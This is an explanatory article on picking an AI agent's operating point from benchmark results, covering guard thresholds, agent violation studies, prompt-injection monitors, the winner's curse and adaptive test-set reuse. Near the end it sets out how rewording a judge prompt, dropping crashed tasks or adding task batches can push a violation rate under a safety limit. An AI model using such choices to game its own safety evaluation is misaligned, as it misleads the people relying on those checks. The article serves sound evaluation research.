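# Choosing an AI agent's operating point on benchmark data, and whether it holds in deployment

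## What an operating point is and how it is chosen on a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser, files or online accounts, to complete multi-step tasks. Developers can set the same agent to act more cautiously or more freely. A freer agent finishes more tasks than one that asks before deleting a file, but it occasionally deletes something the user needed. The operating point is the setting the developer chooses for use. Developers often choose it by running the agent at several settings on a fixed set of benchmark tasks, discarding the settings at which it misbehaves too often, and keeping the remaining one at which it completes the most tasks. The agent then runs at that setting in deployment, on tasks the benchmark may not have included.

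A configuration is everything the developer sets before an agent runs: the model, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it acts), the permissions and, in many systems, a guard. A guard is a classifier or rule that allows an agent's action, blocks it or escalates it, usually to a person. Classifier guards typically give each action a risk score and intervene when the score passes a threshold. A violation is an action or outcome that is unsafe or unauthorised under the evaluation's rules. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, and the violation rate is the share of tasks with at least one violation.

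The same task can count towards both the completion rate and the unsafe rate. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in a user's files and applications, recorded 4,461 unsafe runs, and the agent still completed the task in 4,344 of them (97.4%). A developer who looks only at completion would count those 4,344 runs as successes.

### Discrete settings and thresholds

The developer chooses some parts of a configuration from a set of distinct options, such as the model, the effort level, and whether the permission mode asks before each change. Another such part is the harness, the software around the model that supplies context, passes on tool calls and runs safety checks. *SHE* (2026) treats the harness as an object that can be edited separately from the model. Across the 20 pairings of harness and model in *AgentS4D*, completion ranged from 87.5% to 98.5%. The unsafe share of completed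 runs varied far more, from 49.8% to 92.7%.

A line or two of prompt can change an agent's operating point. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through 1,072 simulated scenarios, once under each of two prompts. The first told the agent it was trusted to operate independently within its normal scope. The second strictly prohibited anything outside normal operations and told the agent to mind the risks of its own actions. The second prompt lowered the violation rate for most models but did little for the Claude models, which had few violations under the first.

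A guard's threshold is more like a dial. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe a guard with two of them. Before each action the guard computes a score p for immediate hazard and a score S that also takes in risk built up over earlier steps. It then applies this rule:

- block the action if p ≥ λ_block
- otherwise hold it if S ≥ λ_hold
- otherwise let it pass

Lowering either λ stops more unsafe actions, which reduces the guard's false-negative rate (the share of unsafe actions it lets through). It also stops more acceptable actions, which raises the false-positive rate. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) varied a comparable setting, a risk budget, on four models. As expected, a larger budget increased utility and reduced safety on each. The paper recommends a budget near 20 as a "practical sweet point", an operating point chosen from benchmark curves.

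A guard without a threshold has no operating point, however good its headline score. The usual headline is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe case scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads a small model's internal activations on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold that Gao had locked for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. (Gao had wanted 40 such cases and labels the test short of support, but zero out of 38 is hard to read kindly.)

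### The rule, on five invented configurations

Write S(c) for the success rate of configuration c, V(c) for its violation rate, and L for the safety limit, the highest violation rate that the developer allows. The usual rule is then:

choose c to maximise S(c), subject to V(c) ≤ L

In this invented example, a developer runs five configurations on the same 200 tasks and allows violations in at most 5% of the tasks (10).

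| Configuration | Tasks completed | Success rate | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks before every change | 112 | 56% | 3 | 1.5% | on the frontier |
| B: as A, at low effort | 104 | 52% | 6 | 3.0% | dominated by A |
| C: acts alone, guard threshold 0.4 | 142 | 71% | 9 | 4.5% | on the frontier, chosen |
| D: as C, at low effort | 138 | 69% | 13 | 6.5% | dominated by C |
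| E: acts alone, guard threshold 0.8 | 156 | 78% | 17 | 8.5% | on the frontier, over the limit |

One configuration dominates another when it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. B and D are dominated, so nobody who cares only about these two rates has a reason to use them. The remaining configurations, A, C and E, form the safety-success frontier. E completes the most tasks but exceeds the limit, so the developer chooses C.

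Other rules can be applied to the same frontier. *SHE* reverses the previous rule, improving safety while keeping utility above a floor. With a floor of 70% success, the developer would again choose C, and with a floor of 75% would have to choose E. Gao gives a rule for guards alone, in which the operator catches as many unsafe cases as possible while keeping false alarms within a set limit. Gao also gives an alternative with no hard limit, in which the operator assigns a weight to each kind of error and maximises the net benefit.

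Even for a developer who prefers a limit on violations, it is useful to work out how many completed tasks they would give up to avoid one violation, because the limit implies a range for that number. Going from A to C gains 30 completed tasks and adds 6 violations, or 5 tasks per violation. Going from C to E gains 14 tasks and adds 8 violations, or 1.75 tasks per violation. C is therefore the best choice for anyone who would give up more than 1.75 completed tasks, but fewer than 5, to avoid one violation. If the violations include wiped databases, 5 tasks is far too few, and the 5% limit was too loose.

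The choice of C is also fragile. Sampling error alone could easily add two violations in 200 tasks, which would raise C's violation rate to 5.5%. Under the rule, the developer would then have to return to A, whose success rate is 15 points lower.

### A published frontier

Real comparisons are less tidy. Lin and colleagues tested seven guards, one at a time, with an agent running on GPT-5.1. The guards were their own DreamGuard and six from other groups (AgentDoG-1.5, SafePred, GuardAgent, PolicyGuard, TRACES and TS-Guard). The test had 100 cases with simulated tools, 48 of them unsafe and 52 benign. Forty of the 100 involved prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that the agent reads. Each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases.

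| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Benign tasks kept (of 52) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 9 (18.8%) | 49 (94.2%) | yes |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 (31.3%) | 47 (90.4%) | no |
| SafePred | 20 (41.7%) | 35 (67.3%) | no |
| GuardAgent | 24 (50.0%) | 40 (76.9%) | no |
| PolicyGuard | 24 (50.0%) | 42 (80.8%) | no |
| TRACES | 27 (56.3%) | 47 (90.4%) | no |
| TS-Guard | 32 (66.7%) | 47 (90.4%) | no |
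| DreamGuard | 35 (72.9%) | 47 (90.4%) | yes |

Only DreamGuard and the unguarded agent remain. DreamGuard is the better choice for most purposes, since it handles 26 more unsafe cases and loses only 2 benign tasks. The rest of the ordering depends on a few cases. Three unsafe cases separate DreamGuard from TS-Guard, five separate TS-Guard from TRACES, and two benign tasks separate PolicyGuard from GuardAgent. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, DreamGuard's safety figure had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, or one case. They report a significant paired test against TS-Guard (p < 0.05). A net lead of three cases in a single run cannot produce a p-value below 0.25 in an exact paired test, so the result presumably depends on repeated runs of the same 48 cases.

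The table also shows only one operating point per guard, although a guard with an adjustable threshold has a curve of them. DreamGuard's point comes from a calibration level of 0.6, nominally the share of safe trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps on a task) allowed to set off a false alert. Another level would give DreamGuard a different point, and other thresholds might change the other guards' points too, so a guard that looks dominated at one threshold might not be dominated at every threshold.

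A developer also cannot compare these figures directly with a safety limit of 5% of tasks, because the violation rate depends on how many tasks are unsafe in real use. DreamGuard missed 13 of the 48 unsafe cases, or 27%. If it missed at the same rate in real use and one task in a hundred carried such a risk, violations would occur in about 0.3% of tasks. If one task in five did, the same guard at the same threshold would allow violations in 5.4% of tasks, which is over the limit.

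### Whether safety and success trade off

The rule assumes a trade-off. A single guard almost automatically involves one, since a stricter threshold stops more actions, including some acceptable ones. It is less clear whether the trade-off holds more generally, and two studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other on this.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that contain a trap, such as asking the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. Plaut trained four small open models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on each followed by the other, and on both at once, then plotted how far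 each training run moved the model on the two scores. The points fell near a downward line, with R² = 0.77, meaning that the line accounts for 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once only produced another point on the line.

Plaut had removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness instructions, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated across the training data (R² = 0.01), so it is unlikely that the scoring produced the line. But the line comes from one training method, one benchmark and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety on the same tasks, while Phi 4, the strongest of the four before training, scored 2.69 and 1.74. An agent can score 3 on both by looking up the missing information before it acts, which the small models did not learn to do.

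Jia and colleagues compared models with each other and found a correlation of the opposite sign. They scored 224 episodes for each of 12 models on violations and on full or partial completion. The two rates had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.853, so models with fewer violations tended to complete more. Llama-3.3-70B had violations in 92.9% of episodes and made progress in 16.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had violations in 0.9% and made progress in 53.6%. The completion figures are less certain because a language model judged them, and when pairs of people checked a sample, they agreed with each other on task progress only 75.6% of the time.

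The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Better models can be better at both completing tasks and avoiding violations, and a comparison across a wide range of models mostly reflects that. But a developer chooses among the configurations on the frontier, and the trade-off appears there even in Jia and colleagues' data. Only two of the 12 models are on the frontier. GLM-5.1 had a completion rate of 62.5% and violations in 16.1% of episodes, compared with 53.6% and 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the developer allows violations in at most 5% of episodes, they must choose Sonnet and give up about 9 percentage points of completion.

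Not all other benchmarks show the cross-model pattern. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found a consistent negative association between completing tasks and following safety rules. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the model with the highest capability score, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 on the safety set, below GLM-5.1 at 59.5. The paper attributes much of the unsafe behaviour to over-execution, in which a capable agent gathers more context or changes more files than the task requires.

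The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on how the benchmark scores rule-breaking. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate that checks tool calls against a company's written policy. In its airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation corrupts the final database, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to replan, so the gate raised success. The ratio of the five-out-of-five pass rate to the single-attempt pass rate rose from 0.51 to 0.67. On retail tasks, the same gate had a slightly negative effect, but the difference was not significant. A developer who wants to know how much caution reduces task success should first check whether the benchmark counts a task as a success when the agent broke the rules to complete it.

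### Five per cent of what

A rate of 5% means little until someone says what it is 5% of. Guards act on single actions, while users and safety limits mostly deal in whole tasks. Suppose a guard wrongly stops an acceptable action with probability p, and a task has n actions. If the errors are independent, all n actions pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

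1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao computes that a guard with a false-alarm rate of p = 5% per action interrupts 22.6% of five-action tasks, 40.1% of ten-action tasks and 64.2% of twenty-action tasks. A developer who wants false alarms in at most 5% of ten-action tasks needs a rate of about 0.5% per action. The same calculation applies to violations.

Independence is a strong assumption. Gao notes that without it, the task rate can lie anywhere from p, when the false alarms all fall in the same tasks, to the smaller of 1 and np, when they are spread across as many tasks as possible. For ten actions at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%, and it can't be narrowed using the per-action rate alone.

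Jia and colleagues tested 180 scenarios in a way that gives a rough check on how dependent steps can be. They ran the scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, and the violation rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If turns were independent, the risk were constant and every episode ran to its limit, the rate would have risen to about 76%. Part of the gap arose because some episodes ended early, and some scenarios are probably much more dangerous than others regardless of length. The practical solution is to count by task from the start, as Lin and colleagues do when they set DreamGuard's thresholds. They take the highest score anywhere in a safe trajectory, so a single alert at any step marks the whole trajectory as a false alarm.

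## Why the best-looking configuration on a test set is often less safe than it looks

Counting by task defines the violation rate, but a benchmark only estimates it. The measured rate equals the true rate, which is the rate the agent would have over an endless supply of similar tasks, plus some luck. The luck comes from which tasks are in the benchmark and from how the agent acts on them, since the same agent can take different steps on a second run.

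If a developer chooses one configuration before testing, good and bad luck in its measured rate balance out on average. But if the developer compares many configurations and keeps the one that looks best, the winner is more likely to have been lucky, so its measured rate is better, on average, than its true rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two versions. The selective version compares the winner's measured result with its own true result, and the global version compares that measured result with the true result of the best option. The selective version matters here because a safety limit applies to the configuration that runs.

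### Ten configurations that should all fail

Take the earlier test of 200 tasks with a limit of 5%, so that a configuration passes with 10 violations or fewer. Suppose a configuration's true violation rate is 7%. It averages 14 violations, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 3.6. Its chance of passing anyway is

P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(200, k) · 0.07^k · 0.93^(200−k), summed over k = 0 to 10, = 16.6%

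A single test thus rejects this configuration about five times in six. If the developer tests ten configurations, all with a true rate of 7%, each on its own fresh set of 200 tasks, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − 0.166)^10, or 16%. In the other 84% of cases, at least one unsafe configuration passes.

| True violation rate | One configuration passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
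| 6% | 34% | 98% |
| 7% | 16.6% | 84% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 8% |

When ten configurations are tested, the test reliably rejects only those with true violation rates of about twice the limit or more. Adding tasks makes it much more reliable. With 1,000 tasks and at most 50 violations allowed, a configuration with a true violation rate of 7% passes about 0.6% of the time, and at least one of ten such configurations passes about 6% of the time.

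The selected configuration also looks comfortably safe. The lowest of the ten violation counts averages 8.7, so the developer would on average report a rate of 4.4% for a configuration whose true rate is 7%.

The usual rule makes this worse because, among the configurations that pass, it picks the one that completes the most tasks. Suppose one of the ten is cautious, with a true violation rate of 3%, and the other nine have a rate of 7% but complete clearly more tasks. The cautious configuration passes 96% of the time, but the developer drops it whenever any of the other nine passes, which happens 80% of the time. In those cases, the developer chooses a configuration that is over the limit even though one within it was available. This is normal on a safety-success frontier, where the riskier configurations also complete more tasks.

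### What changes when all ten run on the same tasks

Developers usually run all the configurations on the same benchmark. The results are then correlated, because a benchmark that happens to have too few dangerous tasks makes every configuration look safer. If the ten configurations behaved identically, they would pass or fail together, and the 84% would fall to 16.6%. If their violation counts had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 55% (treating the counts as normally distributed).

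That is an improvement, but it can mislead. A benchmark easy enough to pass one bad configuration tends to pass several, and a developer who sees four configurations under the limit may take this as confirmation. Because all four were tested on the same 200 tasks, their results can be much closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of luck. They treat each candidate's measured result as its true result, plus an error that all candidates share, plus an error of its own. Choosing the best of K candidates on fresh items then overstates its result, on average, by

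(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

- σ² is the variance of the measured results between candidates: s² from true differences plus e² from each candidate's own error.
- h² = s²/σ² is the part of that variance that is real.
- κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16.

In the example with separate tasks, the ten configurations have the same true rate, so s and h² are both 0. The error σ is 1.8 percentage points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points, compared with the exact binomial figure of 2.6. If the configurations share half of the variance, each one's own error falls to 1.3 points and the overstatement falls to 2.0.

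The shared error does not appear in the formula because it averages to zero over all the benchmarks the developer might have used. But the developer has only one, and if it is easier than average, every configuration looks safer than it is. Comparing the configurations with each other cannot reveal this.

Selection does little harm when the candidates' true violation rates differ by many points, because h² is then close to 1 and most of the winner's measured lead is real. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the noise is 1.8 points, h² is 0.24, and about three quarters of any configuration's measured lead over the group is luck.

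### Revising the agent after seeing its scores

So far we have assumed that the list of configurations was fixed in advance. In practice, a developer runs the benchmark, reads the failures, rewrites the prompt or adds a rule to the guard, and runs the benchmark again. This adaptive reuse of the test set makes each new configuration depend on the particular tasks in the benchmark. Counting only the configurations in the final comparison greatly understates how much selection took place.

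The theory dates from 2015. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, recount its main result, due to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which is that a held-out set stays trustworthy under repeated use if little information about it reaches the person choosing the models. Suppose the feedback can lead to at most M different final models, and the held-out set has n examples. Then with probability 1 − δ, the measured error of every one of those models lies within

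√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true error. In the same year Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates a competitor's score only when a new submission beats the old best, and then shows a rounded figure.

Bertran and colleagues restricted the feedback further, to a single bit: "improved" or "not improved". For 50 submissions, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 examples, the guaranteed margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the last. With 200 examples, those margins are about 12 and 24 points. A sharper version of the bound narrows them by up to half, but they are still of little use for certifying a rate of 5%.

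Such guarantees cover the worst case, and real benchmarks have done better. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set, but the models kept their order. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, and little to overfitting. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting, even though entrants could tune against the public ranking for months.

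A small test set can greatly overstate the accuracy of the configuration it is used to select. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and school mathematics. In each round, the model saw four failures and wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items, which the loop had never used. The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

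The gap between reported and real gains was most misleading when the starting instruction was already good. In the first four runs from such a start, the reported gains for loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang found the same with GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts after a language model reviews failures. When GEPA started from its own best program with 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25 points on each sorting task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

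The 1 to 5 points are the relevant figure here, because a set of 256 items is only slightly larger than the example's 200-task test. The effect is probably smaller for violations, because a rate near 5% is less noisy than an accuracy near 70% (a standard deviation of 1.5 points versus 3.2 over 200 tasks). But Hu and Tang did not test agents, and they expect randomness between an agent's runs to enlarge the effect.

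Fixing failures one at a time may also do little to prevent new ones. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own memory, skills or harness after failed tasks. They tested three revision methods with ten models in four environments. The revisions rescued some of the failed tasks but rarely helped on unseen ones, and sometimes did harm. Bad advice was only part of the reason. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had checked by hand, recovery on the original tasks improved in all five configurations tested, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no better than with no lessons. The study measured task success, so applying its results to safety is a guess. Still, a developer who adds a rule after every violation on a benchmark should expect the benchmark's violation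 rate to fall faster than the real one.

### Two studies in which tuning on the test set did little harm

To measure the harm from choosing a configuration by its test score, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 model variants on five benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with text. They ran each of eight architectures per benchmark 30 times, each time with a fresh split of the data and 30 randomly drawn configurations of settings such as the learning rate. In every run they picked the best configuration twice, once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the test scores of the two picks.

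| Benchmark | Average inflation, by architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no inflation | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (synthetic signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41.2% | none |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48.3% | none |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 12.9% | one neighbouring pair swapped |

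The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 pairings of architecture and benchmark, but mostly smaller than the variation between runs. In many runs, both methods picked the same setting, so there was no inflation. The top-ranked architecture never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can tune on the test set as long as they all do so and disclose it.

That advice is reasonable for a leaderboard. But comparing the inflation with run-to-run variation gives little reassurance to anyone who needs the score itself to be accurate, because inflation always raises the score, while run-to-run variation can also lower it. The search was also mild, with only 30 random settings, none designed in response to an earlier score.

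Bertran and colleagues tested a more adaptive searcher, an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude. It had up to several hundred attempts to train better models on eight datasets, with only the validation score as feedback. Scores on held-out data rose along with the validation scores throughout. To find out why, they had another agent summarise the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave this summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a validation set, so the gains had to come from choices that work in general, such as the optimiser or the batch size.

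The researchers then tried to break the pattern by giving the agent the validation examples and telling it to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the held-out one. Summaries of 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 inflated results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

This explains much of the history and suggests a rough test for developers. An improvement that can be described in a line or two is less likely to be a result of overfitting to the benchmark than one that needs three pages of special cases. However, the validation sets in this study were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples in the classification tasks, and agent benchmarks are usually far smaller.

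### What happens with agents

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used three optimisers, with 200 practice runs each, to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They then tested the improved agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones, running every task twice.

GEPA raised the agent's pass rate on the 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on all 22 tasks the resulting agent passed only 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the starting agent. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it consisted of lessons labelled by individual task. The gains from the other two optimisers did transfer. Meta Harness, which edits the code around the model, reached 68.2% on the 22 tasks, and RELAI-VCL, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do, reached 72.7%.

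GEPA's first gain is only two runs out of 24, and its later shortfall is only one out of 44. The score on 22 tasks also combines ten new tasks with the 12 used in optimisation. If that score includes the earlier runs on those 12, as the paper's separate figure of 65% for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks implies, then GEPA passed 7 of 20 runs on the new tasks, the original agent 10, RELAI-VCL 13 and Meta Harness 14. That would put Meta Harness slightly ahead of RELAI-VCL, which the paper presents as the best at transfer and which its authors' company makes. The study is good evidence that an optimiser can write the answers to a benchmark into a prompt, but weak evidence about which optimiser to use.

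Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, deal with a different form of selection. After picking the best workflow, a careful team may look for the kinds of task on which it does badly. If the team searches through enough kinds, it will find one, and the weakness may be as accidental as the original lead. Their method splits the tasks into two halves and proceeds as follows:

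- On the discovery half, pick the workflow that does best, and search for a rule that gives more weight to tasks where its lead shrinks. The rule may use only features known before the run, such as the tools a task requires.
- Discard rules that rest on too few tasks, and check whether the rule changes when the discovery data change slightly.
- Freeze the workflow and the rule, and repeat the same comparison on the confirmation half.

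Repeated runs of a task resemble each other, so each task counts as one independent observation and all its runs stay in the same half.

They applied this to 80 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Each of two small models ran three workflows twice per task, for 480 episodes per model. For Qwen3-8B, a workflow that plans first and then checks its own work led the basic one by 3.75 points on the discovery half, or three runs out of 80, and by 0.0 on the confirmation half. For Qwen2.5-7B, the winner was a workflow that asks for approval before irreversible actions, but its 2.5-point lead on the confirmation half was too small to establish a difference. None of the ten planned claims for either model survived, and the rules describing the weak spots were too unstable to use.

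A failure to confirm does not show that the workflows are equal. The method had little power with 40 confirmation tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In simulations with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, it found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time. Most agent benchmarks are too small to be split in half and still leave enough tasks to match that rate.

### A stable ranking can still put the winner over the limit

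Tuning on the test set barely mattered across 36,000 models, but a selection score overstated accuracy by up to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops. Much of the gap between these results comes from h², the share of the measured differences between candidates that is real. It rises towards 1 with large test sets and candidates of very different quality, and falls towards 0 when a dozen variants of one prompt are compared on 16 items or 40 tasks.

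The rest of the disagreement depends on how people use the scores. Ranking configurations on a leaderboard only requires their order to be right, but checking them against a safety limit requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Suppose that tuning made each of the invented configurations A to E look exactly one point safer than it is. Their order on violations would not change, but C, the developer's choice, would really be over the limit. Fregonara and colleagues found a near-uniform shift like this for accuracy, with an average size of about one point on two of the three benchmarks in the table. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets, scores fell by more, but the order again stayed the same.

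Even rankings are less reliable for agents than for image classifiers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways to choose a small subset of tasks that ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Choosing the subset by fitting past results gave a rank correlation of 0.99 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.48 on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

No published study appears to have measured how often a configuration chosen because it stayed within a violation limit on a test set exceeds that limit on fresh tasks. The closest work, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), analyses systems that generate N responses, discard those that a safety classifier rejects, and return the one with the highest reward score. Suppose one response in a hundred is unsafe, gets past the classifier, and scores higher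 than any safe response could. The system then returns an unsafe response with a probability of at least 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500, however accurate the classifier is on average. Choosing an operating point follows the same rule, with configurations in place of responses and a 200-task test in place of the classifier. Developers compare tens of configurations more often than hundreds, so the effect should be weaker, but it is in the same direction.

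Choosing from more candidates can also make the final choice worse in absolute terms. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), researchers drew candidates from a pool of 114, kept the one that scored best on a preliminary genomics test, and checked it on the full benchmark. As they drew more candidates, the full-benchmark score of their choice fell, because they were more likely to include one defective candidate that scored highest on the preliminary test. In a pool without such a candidate, the full-benchmark score rose and then levelled off as they drew more.

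Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that developers should evaluate the whole procedure of tuning, choosing and deploying, and report its result on fresh data. The missing study would do this for a safety limit, and it would not be hard to design. A researcher could take a few dozen configurations with results on a thousand or more tasks, repeatedly draw 200 of those tasks, apply the usual selection rule, and count how often the chosen configuration exceeds the limit on the remaining tasks. The results that Jia and colleagues already have for 12 models under two prompts would be enough for a first attempt.

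## Operating points set just under a safety limit

The winner's curse occurs only when there are several candidates to choose from. A developer with one agent and one guard can still end up with an unsafe operating point, because the usual rule raises the violation rate to the safety limit and leaves no margin.

If the measured violation rate is 4%, the limit is 5%, and a looser threshold would complete more tasks, the developer has a reason to keep loosening it until the measured rate reaches 5%. The same thing happens whenever someone maximises one rate under a cap on another. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the classic case, a statistical test that detects as much as possible while keeping its false-alarm rate at or below α. The best test has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out.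 If no threshold gives exactly α, the test decides borderline cases at random, with the probability set to bring the rate up to α.

The same method works on the five invented configurations. C has a violation rate of 4.5%, half a percentage point below the 5% limit. If the developer sends one task in eight, chosen at random, to the riskier configuration E instead, the violation rate rises to 4.5 + (8.5 − 4.5)/8 = 5.0%, and the success rate rises from 71% to 71.9%. This is an improvement under the rule, but it removes the margin. Mixing configurations this way raises the success rate unless the frontier goes flat before the limit, where a looser setting completes no extra tasks.

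A result that barely passes is therefore not suspicious in itself. For example, Xu and colleagues ran one check on their own method that scored 0.701 against a required 0.700, with an interval from 0.671 to 0.730.

### Why a threshold set at the limit breaches it half the time

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and chose the loosest threshold in each that kept the measured false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better. This happened even though the new data came from the same source as the old and there was only one scoring function to choose.

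An example with a guard and 200 benchmark tasks shows why. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true violation rate is exactly 5%. The developer doesn't know λ*, and loosens the guard's threshold as far as possible without an eleventh violation. They go past λ* whenever the benchmark has 10 violations or fewer at λ*. If the tasks are independent, the binomial sum used earlier gives this a probability of 58%. A developer who stops as soon as the tenth violation appears goes past λ* slightly less often, with a probability of 45%. The earlier calculation gave a configuration with a true rate of 7% a 16.6% chance of passing, and this is also the chance that the first developer ends up with a true rate above 7%.

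Using more tasks makes breaches smaller but barely less frequent. With 10,000 tasks and 500 allowed violations, the chance of a breach is still 51%, but the true rate is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the limit, compared with 1.6 points for 200 tasks. To make breaches rare, the developer has to aim below the limit by a margin that calibration can determine.

### How reporting choices move a rate under the limit

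So far the developer has counted every violation the same way, but someone has to decide what counts as a violation, and several defensible decisions can turn a fail into a pass. In this invented example, the limit is again 5%.

| Step | Violations | Tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full run | 28 | 500 | 5.6% |
| Report a second run, with another random seed | 27 | 500 | 5.4% |
| Reword the judge's prompt, which clears one borderline case | 26 | 500 | 5.2% |
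| Exclude 8 tasks whose environments crashed, one with a violation | 25 | 492 | 5.1% |
| Add 20 new tasks, find no violations, and stop | 25 | 512 | 4.9% |

The last step did not require much luck. At a true rate of 5.6%, a batch of 20 tasks has no violations 32% of the time, and if this batch had contained one, the developer could have added another batch. The configuration now passes, although the evidence has barely changed. The 95% confidence interval was 3.9% to 8.0% at the start and 3.3% to 7.1% at the end, and the second interval is calculated as if nobody had made any choices.

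The figure also doesn't reflect severity. An agent that reads 25 files without permission and an agent that deletes 25 users' data get the same 4.9%. A developer who fixes ten trivial violations can loosen the guard and let ten serious ones replace them, and this counts as progress under the rule if the agent completes more tasks.

How large are these effects in real evaluations? The judge, usually a language model that decides whether an output is harmful, seems to matter most. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 potentially harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. With a 5% limit, three of the six models would pass under some wordings and fail under others:

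- GPT-4.1 ranged from 3.2% to 5.2% and would pass under 8 of the 12.
- Kimi K2.5 ranged from 3.9% to 17.7% and would pass under 2.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 4.8% to 21.9% and would pass under 1.

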